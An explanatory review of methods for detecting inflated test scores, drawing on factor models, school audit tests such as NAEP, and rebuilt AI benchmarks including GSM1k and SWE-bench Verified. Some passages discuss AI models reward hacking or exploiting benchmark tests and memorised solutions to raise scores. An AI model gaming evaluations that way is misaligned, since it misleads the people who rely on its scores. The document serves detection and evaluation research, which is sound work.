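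The researchers acknowledge that benchmarks may agree weakly because they define a concept differently, not because they measure it badly. The item response models also assume that each benchmark measures one ability, which some may not. Their two methods sometimes disagreed about a particular pair. But the main findings do not seem to depend on old models, since eight of nine held separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. The most important limit on the capability results is that the analysis did not control for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on nearly everything.

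### Factor models and the general factor

Latent factor models are the standard tool for studying such a general ability. They explain the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved variables, the factors. For one model's scores x on a set of tests,

x = Lf + e

where f holds the model's values on the factors, e holds an error for each test, and L holds the loadings, i.e. how strongly each factor affects each test. With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. In an exploratory analysis the data determine all the loadings. In a confirmatory analysis the researcher decides beforehand which factors can affect which tests, and then checks how well that structure fits.

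A general factor is one that correlates substantially with scores on nearly every test. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *benchmark correlations*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories, although the page's methods note swaps these two figures. Part of this agreement comes from the choice of models. One of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in time in the same order.

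Model size could have the same effect as release date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis, examined 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 19 tasks from a collection of difficult puzzles. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after the author removed the part of each score predicted by the model's number of parameters, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

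An ordinary factor model of these data produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Larger models scored higher on this factor. The thesis treats it as a stand-in for size that earlier studies had mistaken for a general capability. It proposes a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences several capabilities, which produce the task scores with some error. No factor dominated in this model, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

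The size term may not have caused that change. The new statistical model also put the scores on a logistic scale, and a version with that scale but no size term gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size did improve two standard indices that balance fit against complexity. When predicting scores on a task left out of the analysis, the new model had a lower average squared error than an existing method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Controlling for size is still sensible when looking for hacking, since larger models tend to score higher on two benchmarks even if the benchmarks share no specific skill.

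Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures for the same leaderboard's six benchmarks, using more than 4,000 models. A "bifactor" model did best overall, though not by much. It gives each answer three sources:

y = λ_g g + λ_s s + ε

Here g is the general factor, s is a factor specific to one benchmark and unrelated to g, the λs are loadings, and ε is error. An exploit that works on only one benchmark would appear in s, and so would any real skill that only that benchmark tests. Some groups of questions still agreed more closely than this model could explain. Hardy and colleagues also found that information about who contributed a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture did. They warn against attributing this to particular people, because it also reflects each submission's documentation and unknown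 differences in training.

### Residuals for single models

If a general factor predicts most scores well, an evaluator can look for the scores that it predicts badly. A residual is a model's actual score on a benchmark minus the score that its results elsewhere predict. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is how steeply scores on it rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

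Suppose a model's other scores give it a capability of 2.0, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2. The predicted score is σ(1), or 73%. If the model scores 90%, its residual is 17 points. Whether that is suspicious depends on how much scores on the benchmark usually scatter around the prediction. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* treats this scatter as a fixed property of each benchmark. If the typical scatter is 6 points, the residual is 2.8 standard deviations, which would be rare for a single score chosen in advance. But among 1,324 scores, about three would be at least that high by chance if the scatter were normally distributed. The evaluator should also exclude the suspect score when estimating the model's capability, because including it raises the prediction and shrinks the residual.

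The main difficulty is that a specialised model produces the same pattern as reward hacking. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images. The differences between actual and predicted scores cannot show on their own whether a model gained extra points on a coding benchmark by programming better or by exploiting its tests more effectively.

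Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar pattern across many benchmarks. One dimension captured about half the variance in the scores. A second was barely larger than random data would produce. Models high on this second dimension did well at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but badly at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI suggests that the first dimension may reflect a single ability that improves everything, or developers separately improving many unrelated abilities at once. It takes the second dimension as slight evidence for the latter explanation. If that explanation is right, large residuals should be common among models that don't reward hack, which makes them a poorer sign of hacking than they would be if one ability governed everything.

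A residual is even harder to interpret with only two benchmarks. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, across 34 models from ten laboratories. Amin takes each model's distance from the common trend as a sign of which capability its developer emphasised. But a model on the coding side of the trend could have an inflated coding score, an unusually low science score or real strength in programming.

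Comparing more benchmarks of the same skill can help explain an unexpectedly high score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* estimates a model's capability from benchmarks in a single domain. A model that is good at programming should do well on most coding benchmarks, so its residual on any one of them should shrink when the prediction is based on the others. If the model exceeds the prediction on only one coding benchmark, specialisation in coding does not explain the result, although practice on that particular kind of task still could.

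Residuals can also reveal patterns in groups of models. According to the forum post *how far behind are open models*, models that anyone can download are roughly 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private benchmarks, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers of open models may have optimised more for the public tests, or the tests may have leaked into the models' training data. But the comparison covers only eight private and nine public benchmarks, and the two sets may test different skills.

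### Validity as a causal claim

All these methods infer what a test measures from how its scores relate to other scores. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) object that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results, whatever the test correlates with. Two mathematics benchmarks would correlate highly without meeting this condition if larger models had memorised more of the answers to both. And if all the models tested had equal mathematical ability, even a perfect test of it would show no correlation with other tests.

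The opposing view goes back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced construct validity in 1955. They held that an unobservable construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of lawful relations connecting it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers test their interpretation of a score by checking the network's predictions, including which measures should agree and which should not. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes Campbell and Fiske's table as an attempt to make this idea usable, since the network came with no practical procedure. A defender of this tradition can accept that correlations do not prove causation but reply that nobody can directly observe an ability causing a score. The causal claim therefore needs other evidence, including patterns of agreement that rule out a shared format or a general factor.

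The two positions partly address different questions, since Borsboom and colleagues define validity while Cronbach and Meehl's followers are more concerned with how to establish it. The causal definition is useful for reward hacking because it describes the problem directly, as a rise in the score that the ability did not cause. It also favours a different kind of evidence, which comes from changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the score changes. Shao and colleagues suggest such a test for the causal discovery benchmark, in which the variables are shuffled.

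Correlations across models also may not predict what training will do to a single model. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues that a measurement model of differences between people does not support causal conclusions about what happens within one person. For example, faster typists may make fewer errors than slower ones, but any one typist who speeds up will probably make more errors than before. Similarly, two benchmarks may correlate at 0.9 across hundreds of models, yet training one model to score 10 points higher on the first may not raise its score on the second.

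## Audit tests in schools

Education researchers in the United States have spent more than three decades studying what happens to scores on one test when schools work to raise scores on another. Many states and school districts judge their schools by a standardised test, and the results can affect teachers' pay or decide whether a student graduates. This high-stakes test is the training metric, and teachers and students, rather than a model, adapt to it. The sibling measure is an audit test, a lower-stakes test of a similar domain. Researchers compare how much scores on the two tests rise over the same period. If the high-stakes scores rise much more, they suspect score inflation, meaning that scores have risen by more than students' learning has.

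The usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of students in every state. Typically, about 1,750 students in 100 schools represent a state in each subject and grade. Each student answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover more material than an ordinary exam. It gives no results for individual students or schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it. However, states do care how they compare, and *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) describes NAEP as low-stakes but not no-stakes.

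### One district and four tests

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), one of the earliest studies, used a district's former test instead of NAEP. The researchers tested third-grade students in a large, poor urban district that agreed to take part only if it stayed anonymous. Until 1986 the district had used a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the study. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 students in 36 schools.

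The results are in grade equivalents, where 4.3 is the typical score of a student three months into fourth grade. A national average student would have scored 3.7 at the time of year when the district tested. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. After the district switched to Test B, the median fell to 3.7, partly because the new test was unfamiliar and its national norms were more demanding. By 1990 the median on Test B had risen about six months, to 4.3, while the median on Test C had fallen about four months from its 1986 level, to 3.8. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower.

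The researchers gave two more tests to other students in the district. The first was a parallel form of Test B, with different questions but the same design. The second was an alternate test they wrote to cover the same content with other kinds of questions, including open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. These questions are harder, so the researchers used students in two other districts to put the alternate test on the same scale as Test B. The table shows how far students fell short of their own Test B scores in mathematics.

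| Second test | What it shared with Test B | Shortfall in percentile points | Shortfall in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form | Content and format | 0 | 1 |
| Alternate test | Content | 15 | 7 |
| Test C | Subject and multiple-choice format | 16 | 7 |

The first row is evidence against the objection that scores fell because students make less effort on a test that doesn't count. None of the three tests counted, yet scores fell substantially on only two of them. This evidence is not conclusive, because students took the parallel form a few weeks after the real test, and the extra practice could have hidden the effect of lower effort. But practice would have had to offset that effect almost exactly in mathematics, reading and vocabulary, since scores on the parallel form were within one month or two percentile points of those on Test B in all three.

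The same row shows how an audit test can fail. Students had apparently learned things that helped only on tests built like Test B, and the parallel form could not detect this because it was built the same way. A held-out set of questions from an AI benchmark is also a parallel form. It can reveal that a model has memorised particular questions but will probably miss a trick that works on every question of that type.

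The evidence was less consistent in reading. Students scored 7 percentile points lower on the alternate test, but the median student's grade equivalent was the same on Test C as on Test B. The district's reading scores had risen by only one month since it introduced Test B, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, argues in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* that it rests too heavily on this study. The study covered one grade in one district, described its findings as preliminary, and can't be replicated without knowing which district and tests it used. Phelps also asks why anyone should expect two independently written tests to agree, particularly when the curriculum may have changed between 1986 and 1990. A curriculum change could well explain the falling scores on Test C, but it is a weaker explanation for the results on the alternate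 test, which matched the content of Test B and the district's own curriculum framework. The complaint about replication is fair, though anonymity may have been unavoidable, since another district withdrew weeks before testing for fear of being identified.

### State tests compared with NAEP

Later studies used public data on whole states. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) examined the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Gains on the TAAS had been so large that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". To compare them with gains on NAEP, the researchers divided each gain by the standard deviation of students' scores. On this scale, small and large classes in a well-known Tennessee study differed by about 0.25 in third-grade reading.

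Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students in Texas and 0.15 for students of colour, much as they did in the rest of the country. On TAAS, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Texas clearly outpaced the nation on NAEP only in fourth-grade mathematics, where scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 over a slightly earlier period. Students probably made real progress in that subject, but their TAAS gains were still much larger.

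The two tests also showed different gaps between white and black students. In 1998 the average NAEP reading scores of white and black fourth-graders in Texas were one standard deviation apart, slightly further than in 1994. On TAAS the gap was about half as large and shrinking quickly. A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since TAAS was easy enough for some students to answer nearly everything correctly, which holds down the average of the higher-scoring group. But a ceiling also limits gains, so it cannot explain why scores rose more on TAAS than on NAEP.

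Klein and colleagues first looked into TAAS because of an odd result in a separate study of 20 Texas schools. About 2,000 fifth-grade students took TAAS in reading and mathematics and, a few weeks later, three other tests in mathematics and science. The table shows how closely the schools' average scores agreed.

| Pair of measures | Correlation across 20 schools |
|---|---|
| Any two of the three other tests | 0.71 to 0.88 |
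| TAAS reading and TAAS mathematics | 0.85 |
| A TAAS test and one of the other tests | −0.07 to 0.21 |

By the logic of Campbell and Fiske's matrix, this suggests a strong method effect. Schools' average scores in TAAS mathematics correlated closely with their averages in TAAS reading and hardly at all with their averages on another mathematics test. Schools that differed mainly in how hard they prepared for TAAS would produce this pattern. Correlations from 20 schools are imprecise, however. If the true correlation were zero, the observed one could easily fall anywhere between −0.44 and 0.44, although even that range lies well below 0.71. The schools were also from one part of Texas and did not represent the state, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them. Among individual students, TAAS correlated moderately with the other tests, at 0.42 to 0.53, so an evaluator who had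 looked only at students would have seen much less cause for concern.

TAAS and NAEP differed in content and format as well as in their stakes, so differences in the questions might have caused the gap. Jacob (2007) investigated this in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, using results for individual questions on both tests. Several of the more obvious differences, such as NAEP's open-response questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain the faster improvement on TAAS. Differences in skills and formats together did explain it in fourth grade, but not in eighth grade. Fourth-grade TAAS scores could still be inflated, because reallocation and coaching would improve students' results mainly on the skills and formats that were more common on TAAS. The total score would then overstate their progress in mathematics or reading as a whole. The eighth-grade result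 is harder to interpret because the gap remained after these adjustments. Possible causes include cheating, changes in who took the test and finer details of the questions.

### The average gap across states

Texas attracted attention because its gains were exceptional, so it may not be typical. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports two earlier estimates that cover several states. Andrew Ho found in 2007 that gains on state tests between 2003 and 2005 exceeded NAEP gains by an average of 0.08 standard deviations across 26 states. Jacob found an excess of the same size over two-year periods in four states during the 1990s.

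Their own study covers 2009 to 2024 and includes all 50 states and Washington, D.C., wherever a state kept its test unchanged long enough for a comparison. Only about one test in six stayed comparable between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new standards. The researchers left out 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic and the three-year gap. In the remaining 628 pairs of two-year changes, state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. Over the whole period, NAEP scores fell very slightly while state test scores rose, so whether students appeared to be improving could depend on which test was used.

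An excess of 0.05 over two years is small, but if it continued for a decade on the same test, it would add up to 0.25, about the size of the class-size effect in Tennessee. The excess is smaller than the earlier estimates, but it comes from different states and years, so it does not show that inflation has declined. Reardon and colleagues describe the excess without attributing it to a cause. State tests follow each state's curriculum more closely than NAEP does, so honest teaching of that curriculum would produce some excess. The gap was somewhat larger in reading than in mathematics, the reverse of the pattern in the 1991 study. This may be because state tests of "English language arts" sometimes cover skills that NAEP's reading test does not.

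The study also measured how noisy these comparisons are. NAEP tests a sample of students, so chance affects its results. State tests cover nearly everyone, but each year's test has new questions, and the state uses a few repeated ones to work out whether the new test is harder than the old one. The answer varies slightly with the choice of repeated questions, and this variation is called linking error. The researchers estimated that the reliability of two-year changes was only 0.45 for NAEP and between 0.49 and 0.61 for state tests.

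After correcting for this noise, they estimate that changes on the two tests correlate at 0.74 to 0.83, so states that improved more on their own test also tended to improve more on NAEP. But their figures imply that if a state's true gain on its own test was 0.10 standard deviations above average, its NAEP gain was typically only 0.04 to 0.05 above average.

The noise also supports Koretz and Hamilton's warning that a simple comparison of trends is useful only when the disparity is very large. The typical error in a two-year change is about 0.047 standard deviations on NAEP and, from the estimates of linking error, about 0.06 on a state test. The error in the difference between them is then

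√(0.047² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.076

For one state, grade and subject, the excess would have to reach about 0.15, three times the national average, to be distinguishable from zero. Averaging hundreds of comparisons can show that inflation is probably common, but a single comparison is usually too imprecise to show whether a particular state has it.

A very large gap can also arise simply because a state changed its test. Reardon and colleagues rechecked the documents behind every gap above 0.15 and found that a few of the states had in fact changed their tests. As a control, they mixed in cases with small gaps, read the documents without knowing which cases were which, and found no test changes among the small-gap cases.

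### Stakes, security and effort

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps accepts that test scores can be inflated but disputes that high stakes are the cause. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician, reported that elementary students in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. Researchers often cite this as evidence that high stakes inflate scores. Phelps points out that almost none of these tests had formal consequences. Districts bought them, gave them to their own students and sometimes reused the same questions for years. Phelps therefore blames cheating and poor security.

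To test this, Phelps calculated each state's score inflation by taking the amount by which its scores exceeded the national median and subtracting the amount that its NAEP results would justify. Inflation averaged 11.4 percentage points in states with some high-stakes testing and 8.2 in states with none, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a regression that also included security, rotation of questions and NAEP performance, high-stakes states had about 6.5 points less inflation (p = 0.09). This is weak evidence for either side, since the regression covered only 20 states. The regression did not support the security explanation either (p = 0.61), although Phelps notes that states could choose which of their tests to describe, so some answers may not be about the commercial tests. A low NAEP score was the strongest predictor of inflation, but this is partly because Phelps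 subtracted NAEP performance when calculating inflation.

Phelps's argument still matters when choosing an audit test, because low stakes alone do not make a score trustworthy. An administrator who wants good publicity may inflate scores on a test that has no official consequences. Phelps does not extend this criticism to NAEP. Outsiders choose its samples and nobody can trace the results to a school, so schools have neither the opportunity nor the motive to manipulate the results.

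Effort is a more serious problem for comparisons with NAEP, because students trying harder on the day of the high-stakes test could create a gap. Phelps complains that the researchers ignored motivation, which could lead students to learn more when a test has consequences. If that learning is general, it should also raise NAEP scores, so the gap should not grow. Klein and colleagues reply that low effort on NAEP should be fairly constant from year to year, so it would lower the scores without affecting the gains. Koretz and Béguin agree that comparing gains reduces the problem but think some could remain. If a state raised the stakes during the period, for example by making graduation depend on the test, students might begin to try harder on that test alone.

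### Audit questions inside the test

Koretz and Béguin proposed putting audit questions into the high-stakes test itself, a design they call a self-monitoring assessment. The same students answer the audit and ordinary questions on the same day, so differences in effort and in who takes the test largely disappear. If students do better on the ordinary questions than on the audit questions, or improve faster on them, the scores may be inflated.

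They distinguish two kinds of audit question. A content audit covers material that matters to the conclusion but that the test normally leaves out, so it can detect reallocation. A style audit presents familiar material in an unfamiliar way, so it can detect coaching. For example, students could rely on ratios such as 3:4:5 on the Massachusetts exam, so a style audit could include a right triangle whose sides are not all whole numbers. Style does affect scores. In a study of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, people found a mathematics question easier if it resembled an earlier one in both style and content than if it shared only the content.

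Researchers tried something similar early on in Kentucky, which rewarded or penalised schools according to their results on a test known as KIRIS. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. KIRIS reused some questions from year to year, so Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, could check whether schools with large gains did better on reused questions than on new ones. In three of four comparisons in mathematics, new questions were modestly harder, relative to reused ones, for schools with larger gains. There was no such relationship in reading. Koretz and Béguin think this method probably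 underestimated score inflation, because the new questions resembled the reused ones and the same coaching would have helped with both.

The hardest decision is when to add the audit questions. If the designers include them from the first year, before anyone has had time to prepare, they can measure how hard the audit questions are compared with the ordinary ones. But the designers don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers can learn to recognise the audit questions too. If the designers wait a few years, they can study the preparation books and target the tricks schools actually use, but they will have no baseline comparison of difficulty from before schools began preparing.

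Linking makes that loss worse. Suppose that 60% of students answered the repeated questions correctly last year and 70% do so this year, but half of the improvement comes from coaching. The linking procedure treats all of it as a gain in ability and raises everyone's scores. When students do less well on newly added audit questions, the same procedure rates those questions as hard. The inflation is then part of the scale, and no analysis of the test alone can remove it. One remedy is to give both kinds of question to students in another state who have not prepared for the test, though that state has little to gain from helping. Another is to compare schools that do more test preparation with schools that do less, which requires no baseline.

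Three pilot studies have tried audit questions on mathematics tests in three grades. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports that the pilots looked for inflation that earlier research had already documented, and many of the trials detected it. The gap between students' results on ordinary and audit questions was related to school poverty and to whether a student had scored just below the "proficient" mark the year before. Schools have a strong incentive to concentrate on students just below the mark, because a small gain can make them proficient. Other trials found no inflation. Biases in the studies made inflation harder to detect, which may explain some of these results, but the audit questions may also have missed the relevant coaching. A null result is therefore weak evidence that scores are sound unless the same questions have detected inflation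 elsewhere.

### Questions that became unusually easy

Researchers can also look for inflation without writing new questions. One way is to test for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups of equal overall ability have different chances of answering a particular question correctly. Test developers normally look for it to find questions that are unfair to, say, girls or boys. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, adapted the method to changes over time, checking whether some questions became easier than the general improvement in ability would predict.

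In the simplest model from item response theory, if average ability rises from 0 to 0.5, an average student's chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 should rise from 50% to 62%. A rise to 75% would fit the model only if the question's difficulty had fallen to about −0.6. An evaluator would then examine the questions with the largest drops in difficulty to see what they have in common, such as a topic that recurs every year or a format that students can practise.

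Overall ability is hard to measure when coaching may have affected the whole test. Suppose that ability does not change, but coaching makes half of the questions one unit easier. An analysis that infers ability from the total score will show that ability rose by about half a unit, while half of the questions became half a unit easier and the other half became half a unit harder. It would show the same result if ability had risen by a full unit and the other half of the questions had become one unit harder. If coaching made every question easier by the same amount, no question would stand out. Koretz and McCaffrey compare this approach, which anchors the analysis to the score, with one that anchors it to particular questions. The second approach can separate the two explanations, but only if the chosen questions are free of coaching. Audit questions that were in the test from its first year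 could serve as these anchors.

Koretz and McCaffrey explored the method on results from NAEP's own eighth-grade mathematics test between 1990 and 2000. They compared each of five states with large gains and five with small gains to all the other participating states. This is a useful check on the audit test itself, since NAEP gains could also be concentrated in a few kinds of question. But a question can become easier for students without coaching. If a state starts to teach probability a year earlier, its students will improve more on probability than on anything else, and the statistics will look much the same as if teachers had coached them on those questions.

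## Rewritten and refreshed versions of public benchmarks

AI benchmarks are in some ways easier to audit than school exams, because an evaluator can give a model two tests under identical conditions without fatigue or practice from the first affecting its score on the second. Researchers usually rebuild a public benchmark by following the original procedure to produce new questions, then run the same models on both sets and compare the scores. If developers used the public benchmark to train or choose a model, the old set is the training metric and the new one is a sibling measure.

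Researchers get new questions in four main ways. They can write parallel items from scratch or alter old items, for instance by changing the numbers. They can use a date split, which limits the test to questions that first appeared after the model's training data ends. They can also keep a private set that they never publish. These methods overlap, since researchers who write parallel items often keep them private too.

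### ImageNet and harder pictures

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new versions of ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, two image recognition tests that developers had been competing on for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and period as the original and paid crowdworkers to pick out the ones that showed a given object. Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

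They split the change in a model's error rate L into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the wider pools of images they represent. The drop in score has three parts. The first is the adaptivity gap, which arises when developers tune their models to the old test. The second is the distribution gap, which arises when the new pool is harder. The third is chance, which amounts to about one point either way with 10,000 images, too little to explain the drop.

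Recht and colleagues compared models to separate the effect of developers fitting their models to the old ImageNet test from the effect of harder images in the new one. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If developers had been fitting their models to the old test, later models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

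The slope is weaker evidence than it looks because a percentage point doesn't represent the same change at every level of accuracy. The accuracy of AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model lost fewer points (10.7 against 12.5), but its odds of a right answer fell by 46%, compared with 40% for AlexNet. Overfitting is not the only possible explanation for this larger fall. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues propose, accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where s is the classifier's skill, μ and σ are the average and spread of the images' difficulty, and Φ is an S-shaped curve. A larger spread would also bring the models' odds closer together. But the claim that later models were more robust depends on measuring the drop in percentage points. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not rule out overfitting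 that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

Three versions of the new ImageNet test gave more direct evidence that small choices affect difficulty. The versions differed in how many crowdworkers had agreed that each picture showed the object.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |
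| Any image with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three versions, yet accuracy varied by 14 points. An evaluator with only the first version might have concluded that the whole field was overfitting, while one with only the third would have seen nothing wrong. The shares in the table don't fully explain the drop, though. The old test had an average share of 71%, so if this share captured everything that makes a picture difficult, the first version should have been about as hard as the old test.

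The results provide a baseline for judging a single model. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new test was about 1.11 times accuracy on the old test, minus 20.2 percentage points. A model that scored 80% on the old test should therefore score about 68.6% on the new one. A drop of 20 points, rather than the expected 11, would need a separate explanation.

### GSM1k and differences between models

The drops were much less even in language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a rebuilt version of the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K. Human writers produced its 1,205 new problems without help from any language model. Scores fell by as much as 8 points on the new problems. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on them, whatever its size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and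 Anthropic showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out harder questions from the start. They matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, then ran three checks:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one and offered a reward for spotting the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones.
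- Two language models with training data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

None of these checks is decisive. Fourteen people are too few to reveal a modest difference in difficulty, and models that old probably solve too few problems for a difference to show clearly. The uneven drops are better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues compared models with similar GSM8K scores, and harder questions should have lowered those scores by similar amounts. The new problems may even be slightly easier, since some Claude models did better on them. If so, the measured gaps understate the inflation.

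Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorisation caused the gaps by measuring the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability but had almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. The researchers suspect that some developers trained on data modelled on the benchmark, or chose checkpoints by their benchmark scores.

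A lower score on GSM1k than on the public benchmark shows that the public score was exaggerated, but the model may still have much of the ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the training data was clean, either. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and its developer is unlikely to have protected only that one from contamination. The GSM1k paper suggests it is more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the answers.

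### Altered copies, dated questions and paraphrases

Altered copies take less work to make than parallel items because a program can produce them. In one GSM8K problem, James sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 624, or 1,040 if the letters have five pages. A model that has memorized 624 will fail on the altered copy, but a model that has learned to multiply the four numbers in this type of problem will pass, even if it cannot solve an unfamiliar type. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that generates new numbers for every evaluation and never reuses them. Its results suggested substantial contamination on MATH, a harder set of problems, even among leading models. But they point out that new numbers cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

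An evaluator can also split a benchmark by date, which doesn't require rewriting any questions. The AIME has new questions every year, so an evaluator could compare a model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams if its training data ends between them. One exam may be harder than the other, so the evaluator also needs scores from models whose training data ended before both exams, to see how much the scores differ without any exposure. The split won't work for the next generation of models, because their training data will include both exams.

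Paraphrased test questions in the training data weaken all of these checks. Developers commonly remove training text that shares long strings of words with a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking by agents, cites earlier studies in which paraphrased questions got past such filters, and others in which contamination came through datasets derived from benchmarks. Training on paraphrases may raise a model's scores on both the original test and a reworded copy, so comparing the two scores would show no gap.

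Some developers now check training data for test items with similar meaning as well as similar wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K and two years of the AIME. The researchers searched for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same content in different words. Such a search can reduce memorisation, but it would not remove training tasks that give a model practice in a benchmark's general format.

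### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bugs that programmers had already fixed in public Python projects, so both the problems and the solutions are on the internet. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites flawed tests and models' exposure to the solutions.

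OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it left out. The share of flawed tasks among the other 362 may well be lower, because the reviewers had selected tasks that o3 did not solve reliably.

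GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. One of them came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID.

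The two problems make each other worse. When a test rejects correct solutions that differ from the original fix, a model can pass by remembering that fix but not by programming well, so memorization helps most on flawed tasks.

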